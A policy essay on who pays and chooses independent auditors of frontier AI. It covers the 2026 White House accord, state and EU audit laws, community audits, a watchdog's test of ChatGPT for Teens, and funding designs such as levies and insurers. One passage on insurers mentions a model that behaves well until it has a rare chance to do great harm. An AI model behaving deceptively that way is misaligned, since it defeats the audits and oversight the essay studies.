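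Congress could replace this patchwork with national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards and require independent audits, with duties that vary with a developer's size. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also had a section on audits by independent verification organisations. A national audit duty would fill the main gap in the state laws. If the federal law also displaced those laws, its rules on independence would need to be at least as detailed as AB 1405's.

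### The promise to the White House

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers in the accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

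The outside auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a developer sets up software to review 1% of its AI agents' work. An auditor could truthfully report that the software runs as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch a serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of assessment "confirmation".

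The clauses on auditing do not cover several matters that an evaluator would want in a contract:

- **Appointment.** Each company chooses, and the accord sets no qualifications and no test of independence. It doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or protect one from dismissal.
- **Payment.** The company may pay, and nothing prohibits even a fee that depends on the result.
- **Publication.** The auditor reports to the board committee. No clause promises the public a report, a summary or the auditor's name.

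The board committee would be more useful if it also chose the auditor, as Moore and colleagues recommended for financial audits. The accord gives the committee the auditor's reports but does not say that the committee appoints the auditor. A company could easily give it that power without waiting for a law, although the directors making the choice would also want the company to do well.

Under the White House statement of 3 December, as reported by CNA, the companies have until the end of the month to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. An auditor may therefore start before the company has set its standards. This could be useful, because early evaluators can help make standards measurable, as Warburton and colleagues advised for public dialogues. But if the contract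 doesn't define the audit's scope, the company can narrow it later.

A company that had not found an evaluator by 3 December had four weeks left to find one. The deadline might strengthen the position of the few well-known evaluators, since six large companies would want them at the same time. It might equally lead a company to hire a consultancy that already works for it and can start immediately.

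OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the deadline. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as supporting its commitments under the accord. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models are aligned after training, which gives an outsider more room to criticise the company's methods than the accord requires. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, named no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX.

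Anthropic had named Accenture for in-house safety evaluation on 18 September, before the accord. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need to be independent. According to the letter, evaluators should not belong to or be governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on their findings.

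Accenture appears to fail the letter's test on commercial business, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Under AB 1405, the answer would depend on whether that business could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's judgement, and the two companies would no doubt deny that it could. The accord doesn't address this question.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still face doubts about its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Under the accord, a company can hire someone else because it shares this concern or because it expects METR to be strict. Publishing the reason for each appointment would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

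### Two laws that already require audits

Two older laws, one European and one from New York City, go further than the American AI rules by requiring audits, but they let the company hire the auditor. Their record gives some idea of how a compulsory version of the accord might work.

| Rule | Who must have an outside evaluation | Who chooses and normally pays | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
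| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, with two exceptions | Developer | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Developer | Public, through the developer's summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, in the final version | Developer | Public, through the developer's transparency report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
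| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Company being audited | That company | Auditor can lose its status |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Company | Board committee | None in law |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, every year | Platform | Regulators, and the public with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | Employer or software seller | Public, in summary | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 |

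Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not unduly influence the audit. A platform that obstructs its auditor breaks the law, whereas OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information on several grounds.

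The act bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months. The firm must also promise not to sell the platform such services for 12 months after the audit. It may not accept a fee that depends on the audit's result, or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

A ten-year limit still lets an auditor hope for renewal for years. If each annual audit earned a firm €500,000 in profit, a newly appointed auditor could lose up to €4.5 million in future profit by displeasing the platform. By the tenth year it would have no further audits to lose, so the pressure should be greatest at the start, when the auditor also knows least about the business. Even Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. The European limit on consulting only delays the reward for pleasing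 the platform, since a firm can sell related services again after a year.

The rules on publication are probably the act's best feature, because they prevent a bad audit from being hidden, as it could be under the accord or AB 1405. The platform must send the audit report to the regulators and publish it within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version but must give the regulators its reasons. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it will not.

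The European Commission does not rely on the auditors alone. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Annual audits also cover these duties, but the Commission had opened its own investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were complete. The fine shows what a regulator with its own investigators and large penalties can add to audits, though it is not evidence that X's auditors missed anything. The White House accord provides neither investigators nor large penalties.

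New York City's law is much weaker. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a bias audit from the past year to use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software. During the audit, the auditor also must not have an employment relationship with the employer or seller, or a significant financial interest in either. Sellers can commission an audit for their customers to rely on, so the company with the most to gain from a good result may choose the auditor.

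The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the software selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer must publish these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.4 complies by publishing the figure. Employers therefore have much less reason to corrupt the auditor, but those with bad figures have a reason not to publish at all.

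Few employers publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Most of the others may have been complying, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law. Neither researchers nor applicants can tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

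The New York State Comptroller then checked how well the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that an audit requirement achieves little if the regulator doesn't look hard for violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants rarely know that software has ranked them or that the software should have been audited.

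## AI evaluations commissioned by users, affected people and critics

If participants are to commission AI evaluations, somebody has to act for people who may not know that a system has affected them, such as job applicants. Users are the easiest participants to find, since they see what a chatbot tells them and can save the transcript. Workers who help to train a system or take instructions from it may know how it behaves over months of ordinary use. Members of a minority may recognise a harm that an engineer would miss. Developers also consult public panels, which can represent the population fairly well but usually answer questions that somebody else has written.

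Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini argued in 2022 that audits should directly involve the people whom AI systems are most likely to harm. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a paper on auditing search results, argues that a market of expert auditors may discourage them from challenging the status quo, and that people from marginalised communities can uncover harms that technical benchmarks miss.

People can take part in an evaluation without commissioning it. *Democracy and AI*, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes Samiksha, an Indian programme that tests AI models on health, farming, education and law. Workers from Karya, a partner organisation, wrote and judged questions as paid piecework. The programme has more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. The workers supplied much of the content, but the nonprofit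 and its partners, including Microsoft Research, set up the programme. A union would be commissioning an evaluation if it hired its own statistician to test a scheduling system and published the results itself.

### Audits by people without technical training

According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), the researchers who introduced "end-user audits" in 2022 found that community members without technical skills could lead investigations of a large system when they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and presenting it.

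A user who suspects that a content filter blocks harmless slang needs more evidence than one blocked post. She has to gather many harmless posts with and without the slang and compare how often the filter blocks each kind. Software can do most of the tedious work, but someone who knows the slang has to think of testing for this.

In a more recent study, *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer community members with no auditing expertise used a structured list of harms to examine hypothetical scenarios. The researchers consider this a practical framework for community audits, but scenarios can only show what people would look for, not how often a real product causes harm. The researchers also want larger audits of deployed systems.

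A community that finds a fault still has to persuade the company to fix it. *WeAudit* (2025), which describes a system that connects user auditors with AI practitioners, warns of unequal power between the two groups. A company could accept the users' work but fix only the faults that are cheapest to correct. *Queering the Audits* recommends connecting an audit's findings to concrete demands for change. This may lead to changes, but readers who dislike the demands will probably trust the findings less.

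### Tests written by the public

The Collective Intelligence Project's tool Weval lets people without technical skills, such as teachers or local campaigners, turn what they know into tests and run them on several models. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the project worked with the organisation Factum and grassroots groups to ask models practical questions about civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question supplied the local context. An American developer would be unlikely to think of these questions, and a Sri Lankan voter can judge the answers without access to the company.

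In the United States, the project asked about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives to work out what politically unbiased AI would mean. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and the Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as bias. Participants helped set the criteria, which sponsors usually set themselves, but the project still chose the subject and ran the process.

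The project's funders in 2025 included Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI among its partners. The Sri Lankan result was not favourable to any of them, so these ties do not seem to have led to easy tests. The ties would matter more if the project reported that one partner's model was much better than its rivals. The project says that its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models, but it gives no example of a decision that changed.

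### Who evaluates the developers' consultations

A developer's public consultation is a participation exercise much like GM Nation?, with the developer as sponsor. Meta has held community forums on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow, and trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution".

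The best-known assessments of both exercises come from people who helped run them, and the companies presumably paid most of the cost. An organiser can report honestly on its own event, but it is not the independent evaluator the OECD recommends.

Anthropic and its partners mainly compared the new model with one trained on the company's own rules. That comparison is useful for evaluating the model, but it provides little evidence about whether the participants had enough information or whether the company would have accepted rules it disliked.

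OpenAI has also paid for research on public consultation. At a 2024 workshop, the company's Lama Ahmad cited its funding of research on "democratic inputs to AI" as an example of support for independent research, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The researchers may have been completely free to choose their methods, but OpenAI still funded their work.

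An outside evaluation of a developer's forum need not be very difficult. The evaluator could put the forum's questions to a separate, representative sample, as was done for GM Nation? The evaluator would also need the recruitment records and a written account of what the company did with the results. None of this requires access to the model's code, so security is a poor reason for the company to refuse an evaluation.

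### A watchdog tests ChatGPT for Teens

A dispute in October 2026 is a test case for the worries that critics' evaluations are biased and poorly informed. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI had launched a version for teenagers in August and promised, among other things, to alert parents to dangerous conversations.

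For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made. It did refuse explicit sexual role-play.

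To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts from these conversations. In the longer tests, accounts that had discussed such subjects for weeks produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager said.

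OpenAI read a draft and told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had passed the activation period and still sent no alerts, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

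OpenAI's objection weakens the claim about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had presumably also been linked for weeks, so the activation period could explain much of the pattern. Siegel's reply counts against that explanation, but the institute's editorial note does not give the number of accounts on each side of the three-hour line. The objection doesn't explain the missed referrals, which had nothing to do with linking, or why the two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Both alerts after the launch came within an hour, so that part of the service may have improved.

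The testers lacked information, as Rowe and colleagues feared outside evaluators would. But OpenAI added the three-hour rule to its help page only after reviewing the draft, so a parent could easily have made the same mistake. Common Sense Media says in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that it asks companies for information before testing and goes ahead whether or not they reply. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on algorithm audits, argues that disputes over method arise largely because auditors have so little access. In this case the testers lacked only one fact, and they could have accounted for it by waiting an afternoon.

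The worry about bias is harder to settle. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on chatbots and children that does not take effect until July 2027. The institute reported that ChatGPT failed tests related to three of the law's requirements. A group that campaigns for a law has a reason to find that companies need it, and its testers may favour their own side, as the forensic experts did.

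The institute's funding might bias it in the other direction. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the institute's funders, along with earlier ratings of "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and "moderate risk" for Claude. The OpenAI Foundation's money clearly did not get ChatGPT-5 a lenient rating. Claude's rating was milder, but the two products differ, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether Anthropic's money played any part.

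The institute could have done more to rule out bias. It did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed, and it tested before the launch and again after it, so other changes to the model could explain some of the differences. Clinicians could also have scored the answers without knowing which company's chatbot had written them. However, the institute published these limitations, credited the safeguards that worked, and let OpenAI correct factual errors without giving it a say over the findings.

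Other consumer groups run simpler tests. Which?, a British organisation that sells its reviews to subscribers, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and its own experts judged the answers. Its *Can you trust AI* reports frequent mistakes and some risky advice. Subscribers who pay for such tests come fairly close to commissioning them, though they don't choose the questions. In January 2026, two American consumer groups tested five "therapist" characters on the platform Character.AI. Several of the characters encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026).

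### Terms of service and legal risk

A consumer group can find out what a chatbot tells customers, but not why it gives those answers or whether the company already knew about them. Even testing as a customer is difficult on a large scale. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, explains that rate limits and bot-detection software restrict automated tests of the ordinary website. Researchers can send questions through a programming interface instead, but that may bypass the account memory or safety filters that real users encounter. They may therefore have to give up some realism to run a large test.

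The companies' rules add to the risk. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compares the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six restrict what users may enter and how they may use the answers, and prohibit reverse engineering, with some qualifications. Someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may break such rules by asking. According to *Testing the Black Box*, platforms may close the accounts of testers who break their terms, block their internet addresses, send them legal threats or sue them.

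US law also leaves testers at risk of liability. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office indicated that some common testing techniques may not by themselves violate the law against breaking digital locks. But the Office granted no exemption for good-faith AI research, and other techniques may still create liability under that law or under anti-hacking laws. A national charity can ask its lawyers whether a test is legally safe, but a tenants' group that suspects a letting agent's software of discrimination probably can't afford that advice.

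Researchers have proposed a two-part safe harbour for evaluators. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Under the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts or otherwise block their work. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that testers need both, because a company that never sues can still end a project by closing an account. The researchers assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

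HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, has since written a standard promise that companies can adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work, according to CyberScoop. The promise covers research reported to the company while the programme is active, so a company can withdraw the protection for future work, and a tester who wants to go straight to a newspaper may not qualify.

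Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. They add that developers could give most of this protection immediately by publishing explicit permission to test and promising not to retaliate. That would cost a company little, so it would be hard to justify refusing because of the expense.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose combining legal protection with shared reporting of flaws. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that it was often unclear whom to tell about a flaw. A fault in one model can affect every company that builds a product on it, but a researcher who contacts only the developer may never reach those companies. A shared system could also help ordinary users. If 50 people each report one strange refusal to a different company, a pattern may go unnoticed unless someone reads the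 reports together.

Neither remedy pays for testing or gives evaluators access to a company's internal records. A community group with complete legal protection would still need money for staff and would have to judge the company from the outside.

### What happened when developers supplied the evidence

Outside critics who lack evidence can also ask the company for it. The academics who run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, without a commission from developers, have tried different ways of doing this. The index covers 100 kinds of information, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, and gives developers one point for each kind they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two editions, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

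| Edition | Average score | Developers | Criteria | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 | Developers, in reports to the researchers |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Seven developers; researchers for the other six |

The average score rose by 21 points when developers began to submit their own reports. Much of this increase came from developers disclosing new information, on an average of 16.6 criteria. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, although both were scored on the same models as the year before. Inviting developers to take part therefore gave the public more information, but only about companies that chose to provide it.

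However, the rise does not measure the effect of involvement alone. The list of developers changed, though this is probably not the main cause, because the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. Some developers also entered newer models. Companies may also have pointed to public documents that the researchers had missed in 2023, which would raise their scores without making them more open.

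The later fall is even harder to interpret because only nine criteria stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 and 14 points, while IBM gained 31, so the drop in the number of developers taking part doesn't fully explain the lower average scores.

In 2025, reports that the researchers prepared scored about half as high as those from developers. Developers can reveal facts that no outsider could find, which would explain some of the gap, but those that agree to help may also be more open in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six criteria that depend on public material, such as terms of use, which researchers could find without help. Developers that submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Differences between the companies therefore probably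 explain part of the overall gap, though six criteria are too few to show how much.

The 2025 scoring process provides the clearest evidence on developers' involvement. The researchers sent every company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 criteria each, and scores for the same companies on the same criteria rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of the increase must reflect better information, but a persistent company may also have persuaded the scorers to interpret its disclosures generously. Publishing the reason for each changed score would let outsiders see which increases came from better information.

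The researchers made the final decisions on scores, which is an important safeguard. One of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were already final and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

The index is also unusual among evaluations because a company can raise its score just by answering a question. A developer that admits it has never tested a model for some danger may become more transparent without becoming safer. The 9.7-point rise is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could change a safety test's result by commenting on a draft.

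## Proposals to separate an auditor's pay from the developer's choice

Users and critics can evaluate an AI system without the developer's money, but they usually cannot see the developer's records. Several researchers have proposed ways to pay auditors who can see those records but do not rely on the developer for their next job.

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors: through insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, or a mixture of these. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because both should care more about an accurate assessment than about a satisfied client, but they recommend none of the options because there is so little evidence on how well each works. In January 2026 they called for urgent research, and for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

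By early December, progress consisted almost entirely of proposals. Anthropic had called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A policy memo on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page had proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. In November, Kalkar and colleagues published a detailed design for a compulsory fund, but many of the bodies it needs do not exist yet. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the White House accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor, so each company will hire its own.

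The table traces the money in six designs.

| Design | Where the money goes | Who picks the auditor | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pool | Developers pay a shared fund, which pays the auditor | The fund | The fund needs members who are free to leave |
| Regulator's levy | Developers pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which pays the auditor | The public body | The body may protect the industry or its own reputation |
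| Insurers | Developers pay premiums, and the insurer pays the auditor | The insurer | The insurer wants the developer's business and cannot pay for the largest losses |
| Business customers | Customers pay the auditor | One customer or a group | Customers may want reassurance about a product they already use |
| Philanthropy | Donors pay the auditor | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers choose whom to admit | The auditor needs to please its donors |
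| Government testing | Taxpayers pay a public institute | The government | The government may also promote AI companies or buy from them |

### Company pools and compulsory levies

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. At that rate, a company that spends $19 billion would pay roughly $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period.

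Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund and supply the first money, and an independent nonprofit to run it. The industry could still end up controlling the money, as happened with their own precedent, the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists set up this research fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The independent Meridian Institute ran it at first, but in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum hasn't necessarily made bad grants, but an assessment fund would need a rule that names an independent successor in advance.

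A voluntary pool also depends on its members' goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million. The company can't take the money back, and it can't dismiss a critical board member without the agreement of separate trustees, but the board still relies on it to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has a safer arrangement. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly, and its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

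Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. A fund administrator, governed by neither companies nor auditors, would collect fees and assign the work. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and what evidence they would need. A committee would first reject bids that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. The developer could object to its auditor over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

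The administrator would pay the auditor for reaching agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection. It would not need to see the findings, and without knowing them it could not reward a favourable verdict. It would still see reviews of the auditor's quality, so those reviews would have to be fair.

American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, so the idea has a precedent. But an AI levy would draw on far fewer companies, and the people running a fund that gets half its income from one developer might hesitate to upset that developer. The public body might also be slow to admit that an auditor it had approved missed something serious. Kalkar and colleagues would put the administrator inside the body that licenses auditors but govern it separately. Two separate organisations would be safer but more expensive. Two of the paper's authors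 work for an evaluation company that might bid for this work, which is a reason to check their cost estimates more closely than their reasoning.

### Insurers

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's risks itself or hire an auditor to do so. The insurer might have to pay for the damage if it overlooked a danger, so it would have a strong reason to want to learn about problems early.

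Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was safe because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, and they want serious tests. But a cyberattack by an AI agent may harm a company that never bought the model.

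An insurer's financial interest in an accurate audit is limited by the most it can lose. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the insurer can lose no more than $1 billion. If the audit leads to a repair that removes a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, it saves the insurer $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. If it removes a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it saves society $100 million on average but saves the insurer only $100,000, so the insurer would not buy it.

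Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such extreme risks. He would keep public oversight for those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make insurers liable for false ones. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during tests, would reduce the extreme risks too. Security precautions probably would, but it is less obvious that precautions against ordinary losses would reduce the risk from a model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to do great harm.

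Insurers would also have conflicts of interest. They compete for clients, and a manager who earns a bonus on this year's sales may accept a lenient audit if any claims are likely to come years later. After an accident, the insurer would have an incentive to prefer a strict audit, because it could avoid paying if its auditor found that the developer had broken the terms of the policy.

The market is also hard to start. Fortune (2026) published the argument that insurers lack a trusted third party to evaluate catastrophic AI risks, so they need good auditors before they can price the policies that would pay for auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from coverage instead. Their paper is not a neutral source on insurance, because two of its co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, Weil is another co-author, and Brundage lists the company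 among his institute's donors in *The Launch of AVERI*.

### Business customers

Companies that buy AI could pay for audits of it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* puts business spending on AI at $37 billion in 2025, so ten audits at $2 million each would have cost these customers about 0.05% of what they spent. Getting them to share the bill is difficult, because a bank that pays for an audit and publishes it gives its competitors the same information for free. If it keeps the report secret, the public learns nothing. A group of large buyers could avoid this by paying jointly and making the audit a condition of purchase.

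According to Fathom, these customers want independent assurance they can point to, but lack a reliable way to judge its quality. This is a problem because a hospital that has already built its appointment system around a model may prefer a clean certificate to learning of a problem that is expensive to fix, especially if the certificate would help it in court.

Customers often have little inside information. When Michigan's state auditor examined software that the state's unemployment agency had bought, the agency relied on the supplier for the data and failed to provide complete, credible figures on time, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A purchase contract that required the supplier to cooperate might have solved that problem, but paying an auditor would not have.

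### Philanthropy

Donors already pay for much of the independent evaluation work, and METR's recent fundraising shows the sums can be large. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public reports on frontier models. Developers did 68% of them internally. Outside evaluators' funding came from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources more often than chance would explain. The figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other sources.

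A small group of donors can therefore influence which risks receive attention. A donor who worries about engineered pandemics will tend to fund tests for biological weapons, while tests of how a model treats benefit claimants may go unfunded. An evaluator can depend less on any one donor by having many, and Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. But if the donors think alike, having many of them may not broaden the range of risks tested.

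Philanthropy would separate pay from the developer's choice only if a law or contract guaranteed access to evaluators the developer had not picked.

### When governments should do the testing

In 2024 Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, radio equipment and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, checks were costly, and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did more where there were many routine products to check. From this the researchers derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

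1. **Criticality.** Ask how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to verify the company's claims, and how dangerous a leak would be. The higher these are, the more independence matters.
2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them up at reasonable cost. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. **Suitable auditors.** Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers: a public body, an outsider whom a public body appoints, a firm that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

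By this reasoning, public bodies would be directly involved in testing frontier AI for critical risks when that requires access to a model's internal workings. One such test is whether the model could help to build a biological weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could check management procedures, most security systems and standard benchmark scores.

The division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues describe how nine industries arrange their audits but did not measure which arrangements prevented more harm. They assume that audit arrangements work best when they suit the industry's risks. They also concede that the extent of AI's risks is disputed, and the answer to the first step depends on that extent.

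Staffing is the main practical obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public auditors, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They based this on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of specialist outside evaluators probably has a few hundred people. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a determined government can build a capable team. But if several governments tried at once, they would mostly hire people away from private evaluators.

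The US federal AI safety programme, set up in 2023, started smaller. One of its founders writes in Tech Policy Press that the team should have worked inside and alongside the developers but lacked the money and access. Public funding therefore needs to come with a legal right of access to developers.

Governments also have their own interests. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed publicly about whether one of the company's products was too dangerous to sell. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Anthropic objected that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The article took neither side, but noted that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. A government that both tests a model and decides whether to restrict it should let an outside panel check its results, under security clearance if necessary.

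### Safeguards when the developer still pays

Lawmakers have so far preferred to regulate the existing arrangement, in which developers hire their own auditors. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires independent audits, which California and New York left optional. From 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Apart from the fee, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

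Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and must also send the redacted copy to the state. These rules prevent a developer from hiding an unfavorable audit, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

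Limits on dependence are meant to reduce that threat. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as too important when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%. The White House accord has six signatories, so an auditor paid equally by all six would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Taking on other clients is better if enough of that work exists, because a higher threshold permits the dependence the rule is supposed to prevent.

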